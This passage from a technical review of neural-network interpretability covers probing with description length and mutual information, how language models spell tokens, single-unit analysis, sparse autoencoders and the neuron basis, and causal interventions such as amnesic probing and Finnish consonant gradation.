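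Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which transmits the probe's parameters explicitly and counts them in the total code length. It gave similar results to the online code. The table shows the online code's results for ELMo, with Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, real | Kilobits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
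| First LSTM layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones. A word's random tag never changes, but the real tag of *love* depends on the sentence, which the embedding does not include. Encoding the random tags still took far more bits, which means they had a longer description length. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the embeddings wrongly ranked the random tags as easier than the real ones eight times, and description length never did.

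Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. A probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.8 per cent accurate, compared with 95.7 per cent when the parameters above the embeddings were random. The code length was 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 kilobits with the random parameters.

A compression score can exceed 1 even when the vectors are uninformative. If 90 per cent of the labels are "−" and the other two values have 5 per cent each, a probe that ignores the vectors and learns only these frequencies needs 0.57 bits per label and scores 2.8. Researchers therefore have to compare the score with that of a control with the same label frequencies.

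### Is the information always there?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole idea of holding the probe back. They took the purpose of probing to be measuring the mutual information between the labels $T$ and the vectors $R$:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label $T$ before seeing the vector $R$, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. A probe's average loss per label can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of $H(T \mid R)$, regardless of the probe's size. On this view, there is no difference between a probe finding the information in the vector and learning the task.

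A network computes its vectors from the input, so they can't contain more information about a label than the input does. If every input produces different vectors, no information is lost. The state at the *o* of *flog* almost certainly differs from every state produced by any other word. A large enough probe with enough data could therefore identify the word from that one state and predict any of its properties, even if the encoder was untrained. Finding that the information is present is therefore no evidence of what the network has learned.

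Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks because the ideal solution is a lookup table. They saw no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language. They called on researchers to define what makes information easy for a probe to extract, and their own experiments illustrate the need for a definition. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors yielded more information in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they yielded 0.13 bits less. BERT's vectors also identify the word, so a perfect probe could not extract less from them than from fastText's, and probes with limited data evidently measure something other than mutual information.

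Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between a rich vector and a capable probe. They wrote the probe's cost per label as

$$H(T) - I(T; R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. They argue that a low cost can come from informative vectors or from a probe that has learned the task. Strictly, a low cost needs both, because the cost can't fall below $H(T)$ when the vectors carry no information. But a difference in cost between two layers can come from either term, and comparing layers is what most people use probes for.

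Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks are nearly equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' baseline, which replaces the vectors instead of the labels. Their experiment gives this claim little support. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the correlation between the two criteria was 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They call this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlate about as weakly.

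The more useful replies measure how much information a probe with limited computing power can extract from the vectors. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message that contains the enemy's plans but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, though it adds no information in the classical sense. An encoder might do the same when it turns letters into vectors from which a small probe can detect vowel harmony.

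Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measured how much the vectors help a probe with limited data as the number of examples grows. With very few examples, a probe using BERT's large vectors overfitted and predicted grammatical relations worse than one that ignored the vectors. They object to description length because it grows without limit as the dataset grows. The compression score avoids this by using the ratio between description length and the uniform code's length. But the score still tends to rise with the number of items, because the early labels, which take more bits to encode, make up a smaller share of the total, so scores from datasets of different sizes aren't fully comparable.

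*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) takes another approach, measuring what a vector adds to a baseline. With word embeddings as the baseline, parts of speech were accessible in deeper layers than earlier studies had suggested. The same method would suit an inflection network, where the baseline could be the letter itself and the probe would show how much the encoder state adds.

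*Excess Separability* (2026) describes the current consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control, and that a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent from the representation.

### Sound features in seven languages

Astrach and Pinter used description length to look for phonological features in character-level transformers trained on inflection. They converted words from seven languages into phonetic symbols, each standing for one sound. A standard table gave each sound a value of +, − or 0 for every feature, where 0 means the feature is irrelevant to that sound.

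The study trained two kinds of MLP probe. The first predicted a feature of a sound from its embedding. A language has too few sounds to train a probe, so the training data pooled embeddings from several training runs and included each one three times. The second took the vectors from the encoder's last layer for a whole made-up word and predicted whether the word's vowels agreed in a feature such as lip rounding, and if so, in which value.

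In Turkish, stops at the end of a word are voiceless, but many become voiced before a suffix, so *kebap* ("kebab") has the accusative *kebabı*. Voicing had a relatively good compression score in both the embeddings and the encoder. In Hungarian, where a suffix can lengthen or shorten a consonant, length had the highest embedding score of any feature in any of the languages. Backness and rounding, the features behind vowel harmony in Turkish and Hungarian, did not stand out in the embeddings, but the harmony probe scored high on the encoder. Astrach and Pinter conclude that embeddings capture local features well and that the encoder represents long-distance ones better.

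The second half of that conclusion follows partly from the design, because harmony is a property of a whole word and the embedding of one vowel can't contain it. The embedding probe tested for whether a vowel is back, and the harmony probe tested for whether all the vowels in a word agree. The encoder can only compute harmony from the backness of each vowel, so the embeddings must at least let it distinguish back vowels from front ones, even if a probe can't easily learn the difference.

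With shuffled labels, every embedding score was below 1, meaning the probe did worse than the uniform code. Shuffling keeps the label frequencies, so frequencies alone don't explain the scores with real labels. But the control may not rule out memorisation. Each embedding appears three times, so the probe may already have trained on an exact copy of the vector it has to label. With real labels the copies agree, and memorising them shortens the code. If shuffling gave the copies different labels, memorising them would not have helped in the control. A stricter control would use embeddings from untrained networks, with their real labels and the same copies.

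### The network that only copied words

Astrach and Pinter also trained transformers to copy the lemma instead of inflecting it, replacing all the grammatical tags with a "copy" tag. On the embedding probe, these networks scored as well as the inflection networks or better.

This counts against the idea that a network learns phonological features because inflection requires them. To copy *kebap*, a network must distinguish *p* from *b*, but it doesn't need to represent that they differ only in voicing, or that *t* and *d* differ in the same way. *P* never becomes *b* in its training data. If its embeddings reflect voicing at least as clearly as those of a network trained to inflect, learning to inflect can't be necessary for embeddings to reflect voicing.

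Astrach and Pinter called the result surprising and suggested noise in the inflection data as a possible cause. Noise might explain why the inflection networks did no better than the copying ones, but not where the copying networks got the features.

A likely source is the order of sounds in the words. The decoder predicts each sound from the ones before it as well as from the input, and sounds with similar features tend to occur in similar places. The lemmas alone show that Turkish words often end in *p* and rarely in *b*. A network that picks up such patterns might give similar embeddings to similar sounds without learning any rule of inflection. Training a copying network on words with their sounds in random order could test this. If its scores dropped to the level of untrained embeddings, the order of sounds would be the source.

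The result also weakens Astrach and Pinter's claim that a feature's score depends on its importance for the language's morphology. Voicing matters for Turkish inflection, but it also affects which words are possible in Turkish, and a copying network is exposed only to this second effect. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that transformers trained on a language's words learn embeddings that partly reflect its phonological features. This would fit the common practice, which they mention, of training a network to copy words before teaching it to inflect them. During the copying stage, the network may already learn much of what its embeddings have to encode.

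The harmony scores don't settle whether inflection teaches anything more, because Astrach and Pinter didn't compare them with the scores of an untrained encoder.

### How language models spell a token

Most language models take tokens, not letters, as input. A token is often a whole word and has only one embedding, but the models can still write out the letters of a word like *token* when asked. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) investigated where models get this spelling information, using four open models with about seven billion parameters each. They gave the models a few examples of spelled words and then a single token of at least five lowercase letters to spell. Llama 3 spelled 94.4 per cent of the tokens without a mistake, and Amber, the weakest, spelled 58.9 per cent.

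They first trained a separate probe for each of a token's first five letters to read that letter from the token's embedding. For three of the models, the probes scored above 80 per cent on the first letter and lower on each later one. In Amber, even the first letter was hard to read. The probes had to be non-linear, because a linear classifier couldn't extract the letters. Someone who had tried only a linear probe might have concluded that the embeddings contain no information about spelling.

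Hiraoka and Inui tested the MLP on tokens it had not trained on, so it couldn't just memorise their spellings. This makes it less of a concern than usual that the MLP learned the spellings itself instead of finding them in the embeddings. It could still have used related tokens. If *nation* and *national* have similar embeddings, an MLP trained on one can guess the letters of the other. This might raise all five scores, but it wouldn't explain why the first letter is the easiest to predict, because related words usually share more than their first letter.

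They conclude that embeddings do not fully encode a token's letters. That conclusion could be worded more carefully in light of Pimentel and colleagues' argument. An embedding identifies its token, and a token has only one spelling, so the right lookup table would recover every letter. The probes show only that the later letters are hard to extract, and the model's own layers may have to do the lookup.

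To find out where this happens, Hiraoka and Inui gave the models partly spelled tokens, such as *token* followed by *t* and *o*, and trained probes to predict the next letter, *k*, from the vector at the last position. The probes did fairly well in the early layers of most models, worse in the middle ones, and then suddenly much better at what the paper calls the breakthrough layer. In Llama 3, this layer was about 45 per cent of the way up. The jump came at about the same layer when they separated the letters with slashes instead of spaces.

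The high scores near the top are expected because the model predicts its next letter from the last layer's vector at that same position. The breakthrough therefore marks the point at which probes can first detect the next letter at the position where the model is about to write it. The model may have computed the letters earlier, at the position of the token itself, which these probes didn't test.

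The attention weights are consistent with that possibility. Hiraoka and Inui averaged the attention to the token being spelled across all heads in each layer, excluding the marker at the start of the text, which often receives large weights. In three of the four models, attention to the token peaked at exactly the breakthrough layer. With around 30 layers in each model, this is unlikely to be a coincidence. It suggests that the model retrieves information about the spelling at that layer, although the weights can't show what it retrieves. Hiraoka and Inui treat the exception, Amber, as a special case because its embeddings contain so little spelling information, but one exception in four is a reason not to assume that other models behave like the majority.

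They also searched for individual neurons that help with spelling. A neuron here is one number inside a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately between the attention steps. They scored each neuron $w$ by its effect on the probability $P$ of the correct letter:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \frac{\bar{w}}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\left(\frac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}$$

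The formula raises the neuron from near zero to its actual value $\bar{w}$ in $m = 20$ equal steps and averages the gradient over those steps. A neuron counted as a "knowledge neuron" for a letter position if it was in the top 1 per cent for at least 750 of 1,000 tokens.

These neurons were concentrated in the middle layers, roughly near the breakthrough, and near the top. Those for the first letter were more often in the middle layers, while those for later letters were nearer the top. Their name is a little misleading, because a neuron that helps with most tokens, whatever their letters, can hardly store the spelling of any one of them. It more likely helps with the task in general, for example by making the model write a single letter instead of a word.

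In Llama 3, they then switched off the 100 most influential neurons for each letter position. Accuracy fell only modestly when they did this for the first or second letter, and fell more for the third, fourth or fifth. This is better evidence than a probe's score because it shows an effect on the model's output. But they compared the five sets only with each other. Switching off 100 random neurons as well would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy was specific to spelling.

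### Lemmas and endings in 25 language models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models, ranging from BERT to Llama 3.1, for a word's lemma and its grammatical form, the two things an inflection network has to combine. For *walked*, one probe had to predict the lemma *walk* and another the past tense. The texts were in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish.

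Probes could identify the grammatical form from every layer. In English, linear probes did so with roughly 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. The lemma was easy to identify from the early layers but harder from later ones, most of all in Turkish, where accuracy fell from 95 to 25 per cent. Selectivity, which is 1 for a probe with perfect accuracy and no memorising, was between 0.4 and 0.6 for grammatical form and close to zero for the lemma. MLP probes identified the lemma slightly more accurately than linear ones but were less selective, which Li and Subramani take as a sign of memorising.

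They conclude that the high early scores for the lemma mostly reflect surface correlations. The control task can't really establish this. It gives each word form a random label, so a probe can solve it by memorising the label for each form, such as *walked*. Memorisation also works for the real task whenever the form was in the training data. The two scores would then be close even if the model represented *walk* and *walked* as forms of one verb. Training the probe on *walk* and *walks* and testing it on *walked* would separate the two possibilities.

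The result for grammatical form has a different weakness. When a model splits a word into several tokens, Li and Subramani use the vector at the last token, which often contains the word's ending. If that token is *ed*, the probe can identify the past tense from the token alone, without information added by the model's later layers. Comparing the probe with a control that predicts the form from only the word's last few letters would show how much the vectors improve the prediction.

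They also shifted the vectors for words such as *jumped* towards the average for *-ing* forms and used their own linear probe to check whether the grammatical form changed. The probe's classification changed in most models, but they had trained the probe to separate those same groups of vectors. They acknowledge that they did not measure the effect on the text the models write, so the experiment shows that the classification is easy to change, but not whether the model would have written *jumping*.

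## What individual units respond to

A probe combines all the numbers in a vector, but researchers can also follow a single number, called a unit or cell, while the network reads a text. They record its value after every character, then colour the text by that value or list the places where it was furthest from zero. If the coloured stretches all lie between quotation marks, they call it a quotation unit.

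It isn't obvious that one number should mean anything by itself. As with the Turkish sound embeddings, a rotation can change every number in a vector without changing what the network can do. The memory of an LSTM is different. At each character, it updates like this:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

Here $c_{t-1}$ is the old memory, $g_t$ is new content, $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates with values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each unit has its own pair of gates. If a unit's $f_t$ stays very close to 1 and its $i_t$ close to 0, the unit keeps its value over hundreds of characters while its neighbours change. A rotation would mix units with different gates, so the individual numbers matter, but each one need not track something a person would recognise.

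### Line lengths, sentiment and word endings

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) or the Linux source code (6.2 million). One cell started each line with a high value that fell with every character until the line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the brackets after an *if*. One quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed corrections back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short passages and also work on longer ones.

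The networks' predictions are consistent with the names given to these cells. The LSTM predicted line breaks and closing brackets clearly better than a model that used only the last 20 characters, so it must keep some record of earlier text. But the researchers didn't switch the cells off, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from the cells shown in the paper. The paper doesn't report what share of cells were interpretable, though Karpathy informally estimated it at about 5 per cent.

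Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a much larger recurrent network, with 4,096 units, to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews using the network's final state, and noticed that one unit contributed far more than the rest. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone gave the right label 92.30 per cent of the time, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units.

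This is stronger evidence than a coloured text because the unit sorted thousands of reviews that nobody had picked for display. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote, the reviews mostly had the matching sentiment. They infer that this unit holds almost all the information the network retains about sentiment. That inference is too strong, because other units may hold copies of the same information. Training the classifier on the remaining 4,095 units would have tested whether they do.

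Of these studies, the closest to inflection is *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, by Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018). They trained an LSTM with 256 units on seven million characters of English Wikipedia, and listed the five contexts in which each unit's value was furthest from zero. The lists made sense to them for about 40 units, or 16 per cent. One unit responded to closing punctuation, and another to places where *-ion* was likely to follow, as after *concentra*.

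The most interesting unit, a "word unit", often peaked at the last letter of a word. It also peaked after *it* in *its* and after *according* in *accordingly*. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez considered whether the unit marked the end of a familiar string or predicted a space. They preferred the first explanation because the unit didn't peak at a closing bracket, which a space usually follows, and because its correlation with the predicted probability of a space was only 0.08.

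That low figure also casts some doubt on the name they chose. The network should usually predict a space at the end of a real word, so a unit that reliably marked word endings would correlate noticeably with that prediction. Perhaps the unit missed many endings or often fired elsewhere. The lists ignored the sign, so its peaks might also have been positive in some places and negative in others.

They then trained a second network on the first network's frozen states to find the boundaries between morphemes, the meaningful parts of words. Its F1 score was 53.3 overall and depended heavily on whether the letters before the boundary could end a word.

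| Boundary | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a word, where a word could also end | drink+ing | 68.9 |
| Inside a word, where no word could end | dis+like | 27.6 |
| Actual end of a word | drinking | 90.9 |

The network therefore seems to learn morpheme boundaries mainly by extension from word endings. The surrounding text also affected where the second network placed boundaries. It correctly split *in* from *included* after "the English term propaganda", where a preposition could follow, but didn't split *in* from *intensely* after "regions of". These scores are consistent with the word unit's apparent role but don't test it, because the second network took all 256 units as input. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez expect less success in languages where a stem is rarely a word on its own. They considered themselves "lucky" to have found the unit, since a network with different starting parameters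 might not have one.

### When the name is wrong

Three of the word unit's five strongest contexts ended in *predictions*, *contributions* and *connections*. Someone who saw only that list might have labelled it a plural unit or a letter *s* unit.

The opposite mistake is just as easy. Many German words end in *n*, so a unit that responds to *n* can look like one that responds to word endings. Suppose a text has 1,000 letters, with these invented counts:

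| | *n* | Other letters |
|---|---|---|
| End of a word | 80 | 120 |
| Inside a word | 20 | 780 |

A unit that fires on every *n* and nothing else fires 100 times. Eighty of those firings are at the end of a word, although only a fifth of all letters are. Five of its firings, drawn at random, would all be at word endings about a third of the time.

To tell whether a unit responds to the letter *n* or to the end of a word, a researcher has to look at the 20 *n*s that don't end a word, such as the first letter of *nennen* ("to name"), and at the 120 word endings without an *n*, as in *legte*. A letter unit fires in the first group but not the second, and a word-end unit does the reverse. If the unit fires in neither group, it responds only to a final *n*. A list of top examples can't provide this comparison because it leaves out weak responses and endings where the unit doesn't fire.

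*LSTMVis* (2016) presents a tool in which the user selects a phrase, sees which units stay active throughout it, and gets other passages with the same pattern. In its first test, on an artificial language of nested brackets, several units followed the nesting depth. But a search for matching passages mostly returns cases that agree with the user's guess about what a unit responds to. The user still has to look for passages where the unit should fire if the guess is right, but doesn't.

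Aharoni and Goldberg's encoders would need a further control. Half of each encoder reads from right to left, so it always reads the last letter of the word first. A unit in that half could mark word endings simply because the network has just started reading. An untrained encoder would show how much of the signal comes from this starting position.

Choosing the most striking units from a large network can also turn up patterns that arose by chance. In the German text, a unit that peaked at random letters would have a probability of $0.2^5$, or 0.00032, of having five word endings at the top of its list. Among 4,096 such units, about one would show this pattern by chance, and a researcher ready to recognise dozens of different patterns would find more. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of error to the one in a brain-scanning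 study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper notes that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, and argues that researchers should test each finding against a stated alternative. For the word-end unit, the alternatives would include that it responds to the letter *n* and that an untrained network would contain a similar unit.

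### Mixed units and sparse autoencoders

A careful comparison may also show that a unit responds to several unrelated things, or that a feature is spread over several units. Both can happen at once. Let $p$ be 1 inside quotation marks and 0 elsewhere, let $q$ be 1 after a capital letter and 0 elsewhere, and suppose two units have the values

$$u_1 = p + q, \qquad u_2 = p - q$$

The first unit fires for both quotations and capitals, so its top examples look unrelated. Neither unit tracks quotations alone, yet half their sum is exactly the quotation signal $p$, so a linear probe would easily find it. In what researchers call superposition, a layer can even hold more features than it has units, as long as few of them occur together.

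By 2023, many researchers thought that many feed-forward neurons in large language models, the kind Hiraoka and Inui searched for links to spelling, respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) argued that this makes the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding. When a person rated how interpretable the neurons in a small one-layer model were on a 14-point scale, the median score was 0.

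The proposed remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector $x$ as a longer list of features $f$ and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = f\, W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ but penalises active features, so each vector uses only a few. For the two units above, training could produce one feature for $p = (u_1 + u_2)/2$ and another for $q = (u_1 - u_2)/2$. In the small Anthropic model, the median rating for samples of such features was 12.

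However, the autoencoder only approximates the original network. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders for the middle layers of two language models reproduced 70 and 59 per cent of the variance. They compared the learned features with the models' own neurons on eight measures and got similar scores. For one measure, they trained classifiers to detect properties such as sentiment, and the table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

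| Model | Autoencoder features | Own neurons | Same model, random parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 84.6 | 82.7 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 87.9 | 87.6 | 83.7 |

In the last column, an untrained model comes within about five points of the best score, so this measure is weak evidence of what either the neurons or the features have learned.

### Neurons in large language models in 2026

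Several studies in 2026 argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After *The athlete that the managers*, for example, the model should prefer *like* to *likes*. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect, kept the top ones, and fixed the rest at their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to recover nearly all of the model's preference for the right form, which is no more than the number of autoencoder features needed.

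Earlier comparisons used the output of the feed-forward layer, where a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons before that matrix made the necessary set about 100 times smaller. This is evidence against the idea that features are always spread too widely to trace, but it doesn't show that a person can interpret each of the 200 neurons.

In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata made the bolder claim that most neurons are readable. Counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately, Cammarata estimates that in the model Qwen3-32B roughly 90 per cent have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable.

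Better models and tools may explain part of this large change, but the standard for counting matters too. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and finally the phrase *do it yourself*, which doesn't contain *iy*. Cammarata counts the later responses as growing out of the first, and watching the neuron during training gives some independent support for that. Someone with only the finished model might reasonably count two separate functions. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak responses are included.

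The essay divided researchers. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that anyone's understanding covers less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because a neuron can have an understandable function while the computation it belongs to remains obscure.

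In a technical companion published in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in a Qwen model. Given a description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, though, and in the German example "fires on *n*" and "fires on word endings" might both pass this test. In a stricter test, they replaced the neuron's real value at every token with a predicted one. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, but only for strong activations. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

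In one test, switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of a model's activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this test on 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. So a larger model can be sparser and still require a person to examine many more neurons for each token.

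In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word *John* more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This figure excludes neurons that add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a readable neuron isn't necessarily the best detector of the thing it seems to represent.

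These findings come from large language models and, in some cases, image networks. None comes from a small recurrent network like Aharoni and Goldberg's. The units also work differently, because a transformer neuron computes a new value at every token, while an LSTM cell can carry its value from one character of a word to the next.

Small networks would be a good place to test the competing explanations. If superposition is right, a layer with too few units should mix unrelated features. Cammarata instead reports that smaller image networks had broader units, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. In an inflection network with 100 units in each direction, superposition would predict units that respond to, say, both *ä* and a final *t*, while Cammarata's finding would suggest units for whole classes of sounds, such as front vowels.

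## Changing the representations and watching the output

If an inflection network has a unit for front vowels, changing that unit should change the words the network produces. To test this with an intervention, a researcher runs the network, changes some of its internal numbers, lets the rest of the computation continue, and compares the new output with the original. If the output changes, later parts of the network depend on those numbers.

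### Scaling, removing and copying

The simplest intervention multiplies one unit's value by a factor, such as 0 to switch the unit off or −1 to reverse the value's sign.

When a feature is spread over several units, a researcher can remove a direction instead. Let $d$ be a vector of length 1 that points along the feature. The formula subtracts the part of the state $h$ that lies along $d$ and keeps everything else:

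$$h' = h - (h^\top d)\,d$$

In the earlier example, two units have the values $p + q$ and $p - q$, where $p$ marks quotations and $q$ marks capitals. Inside a quotation and after a capital, the state is (2, 0). The quotation direction $d$ is (1, 1) divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and removing the state's component along $d$ leaves (1, −1). This removes the quotation signal and keeps the capital signal intact, whereas switching off either unit would have damaged both. To set the feature to a chosen value $\alpha$, the researcher then adds $\alpha d$ to the result.

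The third method, activation patching, copies activity from one run of the network into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the steps. The researcher runs the network on input A, saves an activation vector, then runs the network on input B with the saved vector in place of B's own. If the output moves towards the answer for A, the vector carried information that the rest of the network uses. The researcher can also copy only the vector's component along one direction.

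Almost any large change can disrupt a network, so these experiments need a control, usually the same change made to random units or directions.

### Switching off a Finnish sound change

Many Finnish nouns change a *p*, *t* or *k* near the end of the stem when they take certain endings. The genitive of *pappi* ("priest") is *papin*, and that of *sopu* ("agreement") is *sovun*. In other nouns the consonant gets stronger, as in *liike* ("motion"), which becomes *liikkeen*. Linguists call all these changes consonant gradation. Some nouns keep the same consonant, such as *auto* ("car"), whose genitive is *auton*, so a network has to learn which nouns change.

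Silfverberg, Tyers and colleagues (2021), in *Do RNN States Encode Abstract Phonological Processes?*, asked whether an inflection network learns gradation as one process or many. Their data contained 17 types of gradation. They trained ten networks, each with an LSTM encoder, soft attention and a different random start, on 4,317 Finnish nouns. The networks got about 95 per cent of new genitives right.

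For each of the 500 units in the encoder state, they compared the average value at consonants that undergo gradation with the average at stem-final consonants that don't. They picked the five units with the largest differences on half of the development words and tested them on the other half. In eight of the ten networks, at least one unit responded significantly to gradation of *p*, *t* and *k* alike. In the third network, unit 487 was positive where a consonant weakens and negative where it strengthens, while unit 484 was positive for *k* and *p* but negative for *t*. Unit 487 also responded strongly to the loanword *basilika* ("basil"), although the network correctly left its *k* unchanged.

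They then multiplied the selected units by factors from 1 down to −25, only at the consonant that should change. For *luukku* ("hatch"), the network could still produce the correct *luukun*, or it could produce *luukkun*, which lacks only the gradation, or something else, such as *luukuukuukkun*.

The effect of scaling varied widely between networks. In the ninth network, scaling produced forms without gradation for over half of the words. In the seventh, the best factor did so for only about 7 per cent, and in the eighth, scaling hardly changed the output. Forms of the third kind also became more common as the factor approached −25. Scaling five random units produced few or no extra forms without gradation.

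The ninth network's output changed the most, although it was one of the two networks without a unit that responded significantly to all types of gradation. The seventh had such a unit, but its output changed very little. Ten networks are too few to be sure, but this suggests that a unit's correlation with gradation is a poor guide to how much the decoder relies on that unit.

The experiment supports the claim that a few units can control whether gradation happens, at least in some networks, but it has weaknesses. Silfverberg and colleagues scaled between one and five units, choosing the number that worked best. The random units were also an easy comparison, because multiplying a value near zero by −25 moves it much less than multiplying a large one. Moving the random units by the same distance would have been fairer. The researchers also claim in the abstract that scaling controls the direction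 of gradation, but they didn't count words in which weakening turned into strengthening.

### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties that probes find in a model to test whether the model needs them. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's vectors, then removed the directions the probe used. They repeated this on what was left until a new probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they checked how well BERT could still predict words from the altered vectors.

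The table gives results for BERT when it could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy was 94 per cent before any directions were removed. The last column gives its accuracy after the same number of random directions were removed.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words right after removal | Words right, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
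| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the start and end of phrases quite well, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, a small sample, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties, because they removed far more directions for some than for others.

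When BERT had to predict hidden words from their context, removing information about coarse parts of speech from its representations cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. After the removal, it replaced *and* with *rotate* in one sentence and *of* with *say* in another. These results would be expected if the removal had affected grammatical categories, since the choice of a noun depends much more on meaning.

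As a further control, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy returned to 97 per cent, so the missing labels were enough to explain the damage. For grammatical relations, it reached only 74 per cent, so the removal had also taken out other information.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these tests with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction for each label, which runs from the average representation of all other items to the average representation of items with that label. LEACE removes the same number of directions and is proven to leave no linear information about the label. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after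 removing random directions instead.

| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases. The method removed 779 directions for grammatical relations, but BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so removing 779 random directions would normally leave nothing. Because the method removes far too much, the failed control isn't evidence that BERT can do without grammatical relations. The gentler methods give smaller effects, but their causes are much clearer.

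### Choosing between "a" and "an"

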